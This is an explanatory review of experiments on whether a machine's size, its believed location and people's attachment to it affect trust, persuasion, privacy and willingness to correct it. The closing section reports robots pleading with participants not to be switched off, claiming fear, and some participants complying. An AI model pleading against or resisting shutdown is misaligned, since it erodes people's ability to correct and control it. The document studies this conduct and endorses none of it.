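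Other research gives more support to the idea that awe changes behaviour. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between awe and prosocial behavior*, combined 459 experimental results and found that awe increased prosocial behaviour overall. The effect was 0.75 standard deviations in collectivist cultures, such as China, but 0.28 in individualist ones, such as the United States. It was also smaller for behaviour observed in real situations, such as picking up pens (0.34), than for questionnaires (0.60).

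These figures help explain the failed replication. The original effect on ethical choices was about 0.6 standard deviations. If its 188 participants were divided equally among the three groups, the replication had about a 97% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.28. The result is therefore good evidence that the original estimate was too high, but weak evidence that awe has no effect. That series did not include a repeat of the experiment with the trees.

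Feeling small may not be the main reason that awe makes people generous. Lin and colleagues estimated that feeling small alone accounted for about 18% of the link. *Dispositional Awe Positively Predicts Prosocial Tendencies* found that people prone to awe were more helpful partly because they felt more connected to others and more empathetic, but it found no such role for feeling small.

### What could carry over to AI

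A few writers have extended the idea of awe from buildings to machines. The historian David Nye, in *American Technological Sublime* (1994), describes how Americans came to feel the same kind of awe at bridges, skyscrapers and factories as they had at Niagara Falls. Morgan Ames (2018), in *Deconstructing the Algorithmic Sublime*, warns against viewing algorithms with similar awe, as too powerful and mysterious to examine. Both arguments are about culture, and neither writer tested experimentally whether awe makes people check a machine less, so everything that follows is an analogy.

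The slowed clicks seem unlikely to carry over to remote AI models. People physically sense a tower's size at once, without anyone explaining it, whereas users of a remote model see only a few lines of text on a phone. Even people who pass the data centre learn almost nothing about the model from seeing the building. The slowing also disappeared when the drawn building was a little farther away, much as a robot's height seemed to matter mainly when it rose above a person's eye level. If the effect requires physical nearness, remote systems are the least likely to produce it.

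Awe could carry over to machines, because it doesn't need a physically large object. Psychologists count fame, number and complexity as forms of vastness, and the film of falling drops inspired awe through intricate detail. Someone who reads that a model learned from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes might feel something similar. We don't know how that feeling would affect oversight. The experiments measured kindness to other people, such as sharing money, which doesn't show whether awe makes people more willing to accept a machine's mistakes.

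Jacobs and Newman offer a closer parallel, because they wrote about correction. A user who notices that a chatbot has given a wrong dose of medicine is in some ways like a tenant who sees a stranger in the lobby. Both may assume that one of the many other users or tenants will report the problem, or that reporting it will achieve nothing. But the chatbot's error can be harder to notice, because a false sentence can look just like a true one. The tenant can see the stranger, and the neighbours who came out to watch the man with the girl needed no special knowledge to suspect that something was wrong.

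The parallel with buildings doesn't clearly favour small AI systems. Jacobs trusted busy streets because many people watched them. Similarly, a model with millions of users has many people who might notice a fault, though each sees only their own conversations. Someone who runs a model on their own laptop may feel entirely responsible for it, as Newman would hope, but nobody else is there to notice an error they miss.

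## Does a machine persuade people more when they believe it is near?

People who ask a chatbot for advice cannot see where the computing happens, but they may have formed a belief about it from an advertisement, a news story about data centres, or a colleague who mentioned that the model runs on a server down the hall. Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied such beliefs by telling people that a computer, or a person they are talking to through one, is nearby or far away.

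### Moon's near and distant computers

Moon (1998) began this line of research with *The Effects of Distance in Local versus Remote Human-Computer Interaction*. According to *So Close and Yet So Far*, a later study of human partners, Moon had people use a computer that they believed was either on their own campus or across the country. Those who thought it was far away were less persuaded by it and less honest with it. Bradner and Mark (2002), in *Why Distance Matters*, add that the dishonesty was self-flattering, since people surveyed by a computer gave more inflated answers about themselves the farther away they believed it was.

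Moon followed this in 1999 with two experiments on persuasion. Nova reprints the abstract in *[Research] Physical distance and persuasion in virtual environment*. Some people communicated with another person through a computer, and others with the computer itself. In both cases, people were persuaded less when they perceived the other party as farther away. They were persuaded most when replies came neither very quickly nor very slowly. *From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025) gives Moon's short delay as 0 to 1 second, the medium one as 5 to 10 seconds and the long one as 13 to 18 seconds.

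Moon concluded that people may judge machines by the same standards they use for human sources, which is close to the view of Reeves and Nass. But Tourangeau (2001) reported experiments on web surveys that found little support for the idea that people treat a computer interface as a social partner. One of these experiments varied how much personal feedback the survey gave rather than its location, so it casts more doubt on Moon's explanation than on her results.

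### The partner in Boston

Bradner and Mark used a human partner instead of a computer. They told some of their 98 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, that their partner was elsewhere in Irvine, and told the others that their partner was in Boston, about 3,000 miles away. In fact, the same woman worked with every student from the room next door, by video or instant messaging.

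The students did three tasks with her. In one, they answered a 40-item questionnaire that detects inflated self-descriptions by counting extreme answers to statements such as "I am a completely rational person". In another, they ranked 12 items in a version of the desert-survival task that Rae later used with telepresence robots. The woman sent back a different ranking, mentioned that she had worked on a research project in a Chilean desert, and followed a script to argue for her ranking. The students then ranked the items again. The more closely their first and final rankings correlated, the less she had persuaded them.

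The third task was a six-round version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chose whether to give away $10 or keep it, and the woman always gave. If both gave, each received $20, and if both kept, each received $10. If only one gave, the giver received nothing and the other received $30.

| Measure | Partner in Irvine | Partner in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated self-descriptions, average score | 1.82 | 2.69 |
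| Correlation between first and final rankings (higher means less persuaded) | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Students who gave the money in round 1 | 67% | 57% |
| Students who gave the money in round 6 | 67% | 78% |

The students described themselves more flatteringly to a distant partner and changed their rankings less in response to her. Video had no detectable advantage over text on any of the tasks.

The effect on persuasion was small, and it is less certain than the paper suggests. The two correlations imply that a typical item moved about 3.9 places when students thought the woman was in Irvine and about 3.5 places when they thought she was in Boston. Bradner and Mark report a significant difference (p < 0.05), but the averages and spreads they give would ordinarily produce a p-value of about 0.18 with groups of this size. They may have transformed the correlations before testing them, as is common,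 but they do not mention it. The result for flattering answers does not have this problem.

The results of the game need similar caution. The reported test of cooperation gives p = 0.07 rather than the stated p < 0.05, and the gap in the first round is about five students. There is better evidence that cooperation with the Boston partner rose between the first round and the last (p < 0.03). One student said he kept the money at first, then tried giving it, and came to trust the woman when she continued to give.

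### Weaker effects in later work

Nearly 20 years later, *So Close and Yet So Far* reported a similar experiment with 65 people. Participants were told that their partner was either on campus or across the country in California, and the partner appeared either on Skype or on a telepresence robot. The tasks included a nine-item version of the desert ranking.

This time, distance had no detectable effect on persuasion. People's final rankings differed from their partner's by an average of 7.47 points when they thought the partner was near and 7.60 when they thought the partner was far away (p = 0.90). People also did not describe themselves more flatteringly to a distant partner. The researchers suggest that distance may matter less now that people are used to talking with faraway friends and colleagues.

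However, an experiment with 65 people had less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Bradner and Mark reported for flattering answers. On the other hand, people's final rankings differed from the partner's by only 7.5 points across nine items, an average of less than one place per item, so the partner had plenty of influence that distance could have reduced.

Believed distance did affect a negotiation over the terms of a job, but the effect depended on the equipment. On Skype, the two sides' scores were closer together when people thought the partner was near, which the researchers took as a sign of cooperation. With the robot, scores tended to be closer when people thought the partner was far away, although this reversal was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The title of work by Henderson (2011), which The Psychologist reported on, also states that more space can improve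 the outcome of a negotiation.

Camera framing can also make a person look nearer without anyone saying where they are. In *The Effects of Visual Proxemic Information in Video Mediated Communication*, Grayson and Coventry (1998) had 30 people play bank customers with £5,000 to invest. A financial adviser on a video link tried to steer them towards one account. Some customers saw little more than the adviser's face, while others saw the head and shoulders with plenty of background.

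Customers who saw the adviser in close-up talked more, averaging 139 turns compared with 101 for those who saw the wider view. Fewer of them chose the account the adviser promoted (43% compared with 53%), but this difference could easily be chance. More of them noticed that the adviser was trying to persuade them (67% compared with 40%), though this difference was not significant either. A speaker who appears close may hold people's attention without persuading them, perhaps because they are more likely to notice the sales pitch.

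### A robot in the room and a robot on a screen

Sharing a room with a robot may matter more than being told where a computer is. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007), Powers, Kiesler and colleagues had 113 people discuss their health habits with either a nursing robot called Pearl or an animated character that resembled it. Some people met Pearl in person. Others saw it live and life-sized on a large screen while it stood in another room. The animated character appeared on either an ordinary monitor or the large screen. In every version, the machine spoke and participants typed their replies.

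| | Character on monitor | Character on large screen | Robot on large screen | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Rated trustworthiness | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |
| Rated competence | 4.70 | 4.69 | 5.05 | 5.34 |
| Words written about their own bad behaviour | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Pieces of advice recalled | 2.5 (both characters) | 2.5 (both characters) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

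The comparison between the two robot conditions is the best test of physical presence, because both used the same machine and it appeared about the same size. People viewed the robot more favourably when it was in the room. They rated its personality more highly and found the conversation more helpful and enjoyable.

Participants' behavior changed much less. The robot asked whether they would exercise, floss and eat salads in the coming week, and those who met it in person were slightly more inclined to agree, but not significantly so (p = 0.08). The researchers then offered everyone a bowl of sweets and health bars, and found no difference in the calories people ate. People disclosed less to the robots than to the animated characters, but it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on the screen.

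The participants who met the robot in person also remembered less of its advice about keeping the mind active. Powers and colleagues suggest that the robot distracted them. Some in that group had trouble understanding its synthetic voice, although the researchers adjusted for this. However, a multiple-choice test showed no difference in memory. If the effect is real, it matters for correcting a machine's mistakes, because people who barely remember what it said will struggle to check it later.

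Enlarging the animated character made no significant difference to people's attitudes or behaviour, even though its head was about 9 cm tall on the monitor and 41 cm on the large screen. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the result does not support the idea that a larger image has more authority.

Liking and influence diverged even more sharply in an earlier experiment by Yamato and colleagues, which Powers and colleagues summarise. A small robot rabbit and an animated rabbit each recommended names for colours. People felt closer to the robot but followed the animated rabbit's recommendations more often.

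*So Close and Yet So Far* also found that a physical body changed how people presented themselves without making their partner more persuasive. People described their own conduct more flatteringly to a partner on the robot than to one on Skype (p = 0.025). This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that people flattered themselves more to a distant computer, but people may want to make a good impression when they feel watched and also feel safe exaggerating to a faraway stranger.

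### Why location might matter

One explanation for the effects of distance is that people favour members of their own group and take a shared location as a sign of belonging to it. Bradner and Mark found partial support for this. Students who thought the woman was in Irvine rated her as more expert on desert survival, although she used the same script with everyone. But they did not feel they had more in common with her.

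This explanation raises a problem for Moon's experiments with computers, because a computer's location usually suggests who owns it. People would probably assume that a computer on campus belonged to their university and that one across the country belonged to somebody else. They might have trusted the nearer computer because of who ran it. An experimenter could separate distance from ownership by telling some people that their own university runs a computer 3,000 miles away, and others that an outside company runs one in the next building. *So Close and Yet So Far* proposes a similar test with human partners, with the distant person at another campus of the same university.

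Bradner and Mark explain the flattering answers differently. Students thought they were less likely to meet the woman if she was in Boston, so they had less reason to fear that she would find them out. This explanation makes sense for a person, but Moon found the same pattern with computers, which nobody expects to meet. Perhaps her participants were thinking of the people who would read their answers.

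Another possibility is that people respond to where a partner seems to be rather than where they believe the partner is. Bradner and Mark asked students to draw where the woman was in relation to them. Among the drawings that fitted a clear category, 27 of the 38 by students who had been told only that she was in the same city, Irvine, showed her right beside them. So did 12 of the 36 by students who thought she was in Boston. In *So Close and Yet So Far*, 24 people who thought their partner was in California drew as instructed, and 14 of them placed the partner in the room with them.

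If persuasion depends on this sense of presence, a remote AI system may already seem near, because its words appear on a phone in the user's hand and its voice comes from a speaker in the kitchen. Running a system locally would then make it little more persuasive, unless something reminded its users where it was. In the experiments, the researchers always told people where their partner was, but a chatbot user may never think about the system's location.

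### What people read into a pause

Moon's finding about delay suggests that people also draw conclusions from timing. An instant reply may seem automatic, a short pause may suggest thought, and a long one may suggest a poor connection or a lack of interest. Earlier studies that Kim and colleagues review differ on which of these matters most. In one, people judged a partner who replied after one second more conscientious than one who took 10 seconds. In others, a delay made a chatbot seem more human.

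Kim and colleagues had 214 students watch a recorded chat in which a customer booked a hotel room through a chatbot. The chatbot replied instantly, after five seconds or after 20 seconds. On a scale from 1 to 7, satisfaction averaged 5.67 with instant replies and 5.62 with five-second delays, but fell to 4.40 with 20-second delays. Adding animated dots, as if someone were typing, raised satisfaction with the slowest chatbot to 5.45. The dots seem to have helped partly by making the chat feel more like a conversation with a person.

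In a second experiment, 164 people watched a customer complain to a chatbot about unexpected charges. People were most willing to use the chatbot after a medium delay of five seconds if it expressed sympathy, but otherwise preferred instant replies to slow ones. The medium delay therefore helped only where the customer might expect some care in the answer. These experiments do not directly test Moon's finding about persuasion, because they measured satisfaction and willingness to use a chatbot, and nobody in them received advice or changed their mind.

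A delay of several seconds is a poor guide to how far away a machine is. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a trip from Irvine to Boston and back adds only about a twentieth of a second. Nearly all of a longer wait comes from computing or from queues of other users. A model on an old laptop may well answer more slowly than a much larger one in a distant data centre, in which case anyone who judged distance by speed would think the larger model was nearer.

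Reading a pause as thought is more reasonable, since some AI systems spend longer on harder questions. But companies can also add pauses for effect, and Kim and colleagues tell businesses that deliberately delaying a chatbot's replies, together with emotional support, can improve customers' opinion of it. If companies follow that advice, a pause will be weaker evidence that the system has worked on the answer.

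### When the nearby source is wrong

In Bradner and Mark's desert task, the woman produced her ranking by reordering each student's own list according to a fixed rule, which always moved the top item to fourth place and the second item to eighth. The ranking reflected no knowledge of deserts, so students who moved towards it were giving way to confident arguments for an arbitrary order. If they did so more readily when they thought she was nearby, then that belief gave her influence unrelated to the quality of her advice.

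A nearby AI system with the same advantage would be harder to resist when it was wrong. Suppose a nurse correctly estimates a dose at 100 mg, and a system recommends 200 mg. If the nurse gives the advice a weight of 0.3, she settles on 130 mg. If learning that the system runs in the hospital's basement raises the weight to 0.4, she settles on 140 mg. The extra 10 mg of error comes from the system's location, which is irrelevant to the correct dose.

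These numbers are only an illustration. None of the experiments counted how many errors people caught, and none involved a language model. The strongest evidence that distance reduces persuasion by machines dates from the late 1990s, when few people regularly used a computer that could converse with them. A language model can answer objections that a scripted program's writers did not foresee, and the strength of its arguments might matter far more than where people believe it is.

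Daily use could also gradually remove the effect. In Bradner and Mark's game, caution towards the distant partner disappeared within six rounds, and people may consult an AI system more than six times in a morning. If the system keeps giving useful answers, its distance should soon stop mattering, at least for cooperation. Bradner and Mark measured persuasion only once, so their experiment does not show whether distance's effect on persuasion also fades.

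After each round of the game, the students learned whether the woman had given or kept her money, so their growing trust rested on evidence. But in ordinary use of AI, someone who asks a chatbot about tax law or a child's rash may never find out whether the answer was right. Their initial caution could fade in the same way if they notice no mistakes, even when the chatbot has made some.

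## Do people trust an AI system more when it runs on their own device?

People who favour local AI systems usually base their argument on privacy rather than on how far the system is from the user. They expect users to trust a system more if what they tell it never leaves their device. Researchers have tested this mainly by measuring how safe people feel and how much they disclose. This research provides little evidence on whether people also believe a local system's answers more readily or check them less.

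When a model runs on the user's phone or laptop, the question, any attached files and the answer can stay there, and the device needs a network only to download the model and its updates. With a remote system, the device has to send the provider the question, along with any files and earlier messages the model needs. The provider can keep a copy and may use it to train later models.

A device that does its own computing can still reveal information about its owner. If a phone chooses which adverts to show but fetches each one from a server, whoever runs the server can work out the owner's interests from the adverts requested. Kobsa and Knijnenburg (2014), in *Let's Do It at My Place Instead?*, note that the phone can avoid this by downloading every advert in advance, but that this would not work for tens of thousands of films.

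### An app that kept its data on the phone

By 2014, several computer scientists had claimed that people would worry less about their privacy if apps personalized recommendations on the user's own device. Nobody had tested this, so Kobsa and Knijnenburg ran an experiment with 390 Android phone owners in the United States.

The researchers described an app named Check-it-Out, which would track a person's web browsing, email, Facebook posts, music and calls to make recommendations. For example, it might tell someone who had searched for dishwashers about a sale on kitchen appliances. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the description. In one, all the data stayed on the phone. In the others, it went to Amazon, to an invented company called American Personalization, or to "the Cloud", which the researchers did not explain further.

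Participants took a quick test on what they had read, and those who failed it twice could not continue. The rest averaged 13.4 out of 15 on a longer test, so most knew where their data was supposed to go. They then installed the app, which encouraged the phone group to switch off their network connection and required the others to have theirs on. It asked 12 questions about the person, on subjects such as income and politics, and made 12 requests to track things such as location and calendar entries. People could refuse any of them.

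Finally, participants rated how well protected they felt their data was, how worried they were about the app's handling of their privacy, and how satisfied they expected to be with the app. Perceived protection comes closest to trust, because it covers whether the phone or company would keep the data safe and not share it. The table gives the ratings in standard deviations above or below the phone group's.

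| | Own phone | American Personalization | Amazon | "The Cloud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived protection | 0 | −0.46 | +0.24 | −0.58 |
| Privacy concerns | 0 | +0.26 | +0.37 | +0.36 |
| Expected satisfaction | 0 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Questions answered and requests granted | 68.7% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 68.7% |

People felt safer with Amazon than with their own phone (p = 0.023), and safer with their phone than with the invented company or the Cloud. The gap between Amazon and the Cloud was 0.83 standard deviations, wider than the gap between the phone and any remote option. Who held the data therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it left the phone. This supports the suspicion that people in Moon's experiments responded partly to who owned a distant computer.

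Amazon may have had an advantage with these participants. Many came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and some of those who came through Craigslist received Amazon vouchers. However, Kobsa and Knijnenburg report that leaving out any one source of participants did not change the results.

The phone group had the fewest privacy concerns, but the evidence for this is weaker than the researchers' conclusion implies. Its ratings differed significantly from those of the Amazon group (p = 0.032) and the Cloud group (p = 0.027), but the overall difference across all four groups was not significant (p = 0.107). Expected satisfaction did not differ significantly either.

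The wording of the questions may explain why people felt well protected by Amazon yet had more concerns when their data went there. The questions about protection were about Amazon, while those about concerns were about the app, such as whether it had too much information. A person can believe that Amazon guards data well and still dislike how much an app sends it.

These attitudes made almost no difference to what people disclosed. The four groups were within about two percentage points of one another, but agreement varied widely by request. About 95% of people described their phone's data plan, 18% allowed the app to use the microphone, 16% let it see their email, and nobody let it track their credit card purchases. People's decisions depended on the kind of data requested, and seemingly very little on where it would go.

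They also knew far more about the app than most people know about the software on their phones. Ordinarily, nobody tests users on where their data goes, and some users of social media apps have been surprised to find an AI model on their own device.

### The fear of losing the phone

Local processing protects data from a distant company but leaves it on a device that people can drop, lend or lose. When Kobsa and Knijnenburg tested their materials on 16 people, some said they worried about losing their phone or having it stolen. Earlier studies had found the same worry, and some people in one of them kept nothing sensitive on their phones because of it. This may be why the phone did not score higher than Amazon on perceived protection.

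The researchers fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how much such a fear might matter. In their model, where the data goes affects how protected people feel. That feeling affects their concerns and expected satisfaction, which then affect what they disclose. The model gives separate estimates for each destination, again in standard deviations.

| If perceived protection rises by 1, then | Own phone | American Personalization | Amazon | "The Cloud" |
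|---|---|---|---|---|
| privacy concerns change by | −0.72 | −0.90 | −0.31 | −0.46 |
| expected satisfaction changes by | +0.45 | +0.92 | +0.50 | +0.33 |

Concerns and satisfaction then affect different kinds of disclosure. A rise of one standard deviation in concerns lowers the odds that someone answers a personal question by 22%. For a person with average attitudes, the chance of answering falls from about 75% to 70%. A similar rise in satisfaction raises the odds of allowing tracking by 18%, which takes the chance from about 52% to 56%. The model showed no clear effect of concerns on allowing tracking or of satisfaction on answering personal questions.

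The researchers also asked people in the phone group how protected they would feel if they could lock a lost phone remotely. Their ratings rose by 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the phone above Amazon if the two figures are comparable. Automatic backups raised ratings by only about 0.10. People seem to have worried more about a stranger reading their data than about losing it.

The effect shrinks at each step of the model. The extra 0.43 in perceived protection lowers concerns by 0.31 (0.43 × 0.72) and raises satisfaction by 0.19 (0.43 × 0.45). The odds of disclosure then rise by 7.4% for personal questions and 5.1% for tracking, which is little more than one percentage point in each case. The phone's lead in disclosure was so small to begin with that Kobsa and Knijnenburg describe this increase as roughly doubling it.

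Even these small effects are uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned where the data would go, but not how protected people felt. They also measured attitudes after people had answered the app's questions, so someone who had just revealed a lot might have decided that the app was harmless. Nobody in the experiment used a phone with the extra lock, so the rise in disclosure was predicted by the model rather than observed. Remote locking is now standard on smartphones, so a repeat of the experiment might produce results more favorable to local processing.

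### People who already run their own models

The Check-it-Out app recommended concerts and household goods, whereas people tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages. *AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 people about what they share with chatbots. Of these, 138 used only online services such as ChatGPT, 41 used only a local model, 122 used both and 121 used no chatbot.

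People who used both local models and online services reported telling the online services more. This is the opposite of what might be expected if people turned to local models to keep their secrets from companies.

| | Online services only | Online services and a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Use online services at least once a day | about 42% | over 70% |
| Use online services for emotional support | 12% | 40% |
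| Never tell them about mental health | 54.3% | 19.7% |
| Never tell them about religion | 62.3% | 29.5% |
| Never tell them account passwords and similar details | 92% | 83% |

Greater use probably explains much of the difference. Someone who uses a chatbot for comfort has more reason to mention depression than someone who uses it only to tidy up emails. Zufferey and colleagues asked people how often they shared each kind of information when it was relevant, which should have reduced this problem. But people who never had a reason to share a kind of information would probably still have answered "never".

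People who ran local models and people who used only online services did not differ significantly in how much they would mind a service having any of the types of data the survey listed. About half of the local users gave privacy as a reason for sometimes using a local model, though more mentioned availability. Local users were also more likely to turn first to an online chatbot service for help with investing money (24.5% of all local users, compared with 7.2% of people who used only online services).

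The survey doesn't show how much people trust a local model, or whether they confide in it more than in a remote one, because the researchers told local users to answer the questions about sharing and worry only with online services in mind. If a man asked ChatGPT about his insomnia but told only the model on his laptop about his affair, the survey would record only the insomnia.

The survey also shows only a correlation between the two habits. Running a local model might make people more relaxed about chatbots in general, but it is at least as likely that enthusiasts try every kind of chatbot and use them all for more things. A better test would give each participant a local and a remote system for a month each, in random order, and compare what they confided to each.

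It is also uncertain how many of the local users ran a model themselves. When Zufferey and colleagues screened 1,993 people for the survey, 36% of those who used online services said they also used a local model, a share that surprised the researchers. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), which reused the survey's data, reproduces the question. The survey asked whether people used "your own local chatbot instance" based only on locally stored data, and gave Llama and Mistral as examples. Someone with a chatbot app on their phone might well have said yes, even though the app sends every question to a data centre. Zufferey and colleagues did not ask which model or software people used, so they could not check.

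If many people did misunderstand the question, they could also trust a remote system because they think it runs locally. A user who sees an app's icon on their screen may assume that the conversation stays on the device.

### Sealing off part of a distant computer

Engineers have tried to give remote systems some of the privacy of local ones by using trusted execution environments. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a computer where a program can work on data that the rest of the computer, including any malicious software on it, cannot read or alter. It can also send the user's device proof that it is running the expected code, so the device can verify this without relying on the provider's assurance.

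Most people have never heard of this technology, so they are unlikely to trust it unless someone explains it. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 966 adults in the United States, about 7% of whom already knew of it. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that would collect personal data. In every version, the data would be stored in a sealed area in the cloud, and in some, it would be collected to develop AI.

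In the first survey, 469 people each read one of 12 explanations. Plain descriptions of a specific danger the technology prevents worked best, but no explanation made people noticeably more willing to take part or buy the device. Between 20% and 22% said they definitely would, and just over half said they might. About a quarter thought their data would be completely safe. Only one type of explanation made people feel significantly safer, and it did so in only one of the four scenarios.

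The second survey helps explain why. Some of its 497 participants read an explanation or a list of answers to common questions, while others learned only that the system had a sealed area. Among those given more information, 80.3% said the sealed area made their data feel definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of the rest. But the information did not significantly change their worries about the people handling the data, the organisation collecting it or its purpose.

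That worry was reasonable, since the researchers or developers in these stories had permission to see the data. In the first survey, 87.2% of participants knew that the team could see their data, but only 57.2% realised that the same people could steal it for their own gain. In two cases, the list of answers made people less likely to recognise a limit of the technology, so information meant to reassure people can also give them too much confidence.

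Some participants distrusted the name itself because they read it as an instruction to trust something. An earlier study by Musale and colleagues had more encouraging results. According to McCall and colleagues, it found that people were more comfortable with home devices collecting their data when they knew that a sealed area in the cloud would protect it, especially if they understood what that area was. The results may differ because Musale and colleagues asked about specific kinds of data sharing, whereas McCall and colleagues asked about safety in general.

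Neither survey by McCall and colleagues can show whether people would trust a sealed remote system as much as a local one, because no participant considered either a device that kept its data at home or ordinary cloud storage without a sealed area. A chatbot provider could design its system so that no employee can read the conversations, which would address the worry about who has access. People might respond better to that promise than they did to a sealed area that a whole research team could enter.

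### What stays behind on a local machine

Zufferey and colleagues saw no privacy issue with local models, so they left them out of their questions about sharing. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested that assumption on three popular programs in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*. LM Studio and Ollama are applications for chatting with open-weight models on one's own computer, and llama.cpp is an engine that runs such models. They put a unique random code in each prompt, then looked for it in places where it should not have been.

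Tests supported the main promise of local processing, that prompts stay on the user's device. Researchers saw no attempt to contact an outside computer during 205 sessions with Ollama, and saw no prompts leave the machine in a similar test of LM Studio. They also fed more than 12 million test files to the part of llama.cpp that loads models, to check whether a corrupted model file could compromise the system, and none did.

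However, LM Studio's default settings saved the prompts as readable text in a log file, where the researchers could still find them days later. Changing one setting and restarting the program stopped this, but users would have to know that the setting existed. The researchers found no such copies in the Ollama files they examined. Kobsa and Knijnenburg's participants had reason to fear this kind of log, because anyone who gets into a stolen laptop can read it.

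Prompts also stayed in the computer's working memory. After 12 people in turn had used the same running copy of llama.cpp, the researchers recovered text from 11 of them. Modifying the program to wipe some of this memory reduced the number of copies from 110 to 78, but text from 11 people was still exposed. In a related test, the researchers found no copies in the memory they examined after shutting the program down. To exploit this, an intruder would need to run software on the computer, perhaps a malicious browser extension, so it is a smaller danger than the log file for most people.

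The most serious failure affected people who share a local system. When llama.cpp runs as a server for several users, it can save their conversations. In all 200 attempts, a user with a valid password-like key could load another user's conversation. When the researchers then asked the model to continue the conversation, it repeated the other person's secret 126 times. This flaw doesn't affect someone who runs a model alone on a laptop, but it could expose private conversations at a school or clinic where everyone shares one model.

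Owners can also expose local systems to outsiders by accident. In July 2026, researchers counted 32,723 copies of Ollama that anyone could reach over the internet. They did not try to read any conversations, so the count shows only how many machines were exposed.

These findings come from a preprint and apply to particular versions and settings of the programs. The researchers reported the flaws to the developers, who may fix them. The findings do not show that remote services are safer, because the researchers did not run the same tests on a commercial provider. An outsider usually could not run them, since inspecting a program's memory and log files requires access to the computer it runs on.

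How much privacy a local system offers depends on who the user wants to keep information from. A company's lawyers may care most that a client's documents never reach another firm's servers, so a local model suits them well. A teenager with questions about sex may not mind if a distant company stores those questions, but may mind very much if a parent can open the log on the family computer.

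## Do people grow more attached to small machines, and less willing to switch them off?

Switching a machine off is the simplest way to correct it, and its owner can usually do so without asking anyone. The worry is that people become fond of small, friendly devices and then hesitate to switch them off. This assumes both that smallness encourages attachment and that attachment makes people slower to intervene. Most of the experiments address the second claim, and they used small robots that people had known for a few minutes.

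### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face. The robot suggested either good or poor moves, and it either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After eight minutes, an experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, and the robot begged to stay on. As they turned the dial to shut it down, its speech slowed and then stopped.

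All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Those with the clever, polite robot took an average of 34.5 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the robot that was only clever, 17.7 for the one that was only polite, and 11.8 for the one that was neither. Only eight people met the clever, polite robot, and their times varied widely, so Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. The times also included the robot's pleading, so some people may have been letting it finish. The paper describes participants as alone in the room and free to leave the robot on, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reported that an observing scientist forced them to switch it off.

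Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, gave participants a more explicit choice. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about 10 minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 cm tall. The robot joked and talked about itself with some of them and kept to the task with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot objected and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

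Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few said they had a free choice, were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong. The robot's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to the decision (p = 0.24).

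Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, tested whether a robot's plea would still work against a direct instruction. They told 106 students to switch off a Nao robot after a task in which the students guided it across a board or described a route to it. When the students were about to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five did not switch it off, although this figure seems to include some who told the experimenter they did not know what to do. Whether the students had worked as the robot's supervisor or as its equal made no detectable difference.

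| | Bartneck and colleagues | Horstmann and colleagues, no plea | Horstmann and colleagues, plea | Őrsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | iCat | Nao | Nao | Nao |
| What people heard from the experimenter | Switch it off | You can if you like | You can if you like | Switch it off |
| Robot pleaded | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Participants | 38 | 42 | 43 | 106 |
| Left it on | 0 | 1 (2%) | 13 (30%) | 35 (33%) |

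The two experiments with a pleading Nao agree closely, but only the third column of the table has a proper comparison group. Őrsi and colleagues had no group without a plea, so they cannot say how many students would have left the robot on anyway.

Chance cannot explain why all 38 people switched the iCat off. If a third of people were inclined to leave it on, the odds of that would be about one in five million. The robots differed in both their appearance and their pleas. Nao said it was afraid, and the most common reason people gave for leaving it on was pity for that fear. In the example that Bartneck and colleagues quote, the iCat expressed disbelief that the participant would switch it off. A claim of fear may have more effect than a protest, but none of these experiments compared the two.

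People who left the robot on were complying with its request, but they had not necessarily grown attached to it. Horstmann and colleagues found that people who liked the robot more felt more stress after the decision but did not hesitate longer. Among people who switched off a pleading robot, those whose earlier interaction with it had been businesslike took 14.4 seconds on average, and those whose interaction had been friendly took 6.2 seconds. The researchers suggest that the businesslike robot's emotional outburst confused people. If so, some of the delay came from surprise rather than affection.

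None of these experiments varied the robot's size, so they show the effects of a sociable manner and a plea. A direct test would have the same robot make the same plea at two heights. If 30% of people spared the short one and 15% spared the tall one, the test would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The service table that got more help when it was short gives some reason to expect such a result, but that evidence was weak.

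People don't always spare small robots. In another experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot, a Microbug, with a hammer. Most giggled or laughed as they did it, possibly as a release of tension. In Oberlender and Erel's account of the experiment, people felt more guilt and shame when the robot had behaved intelligently.

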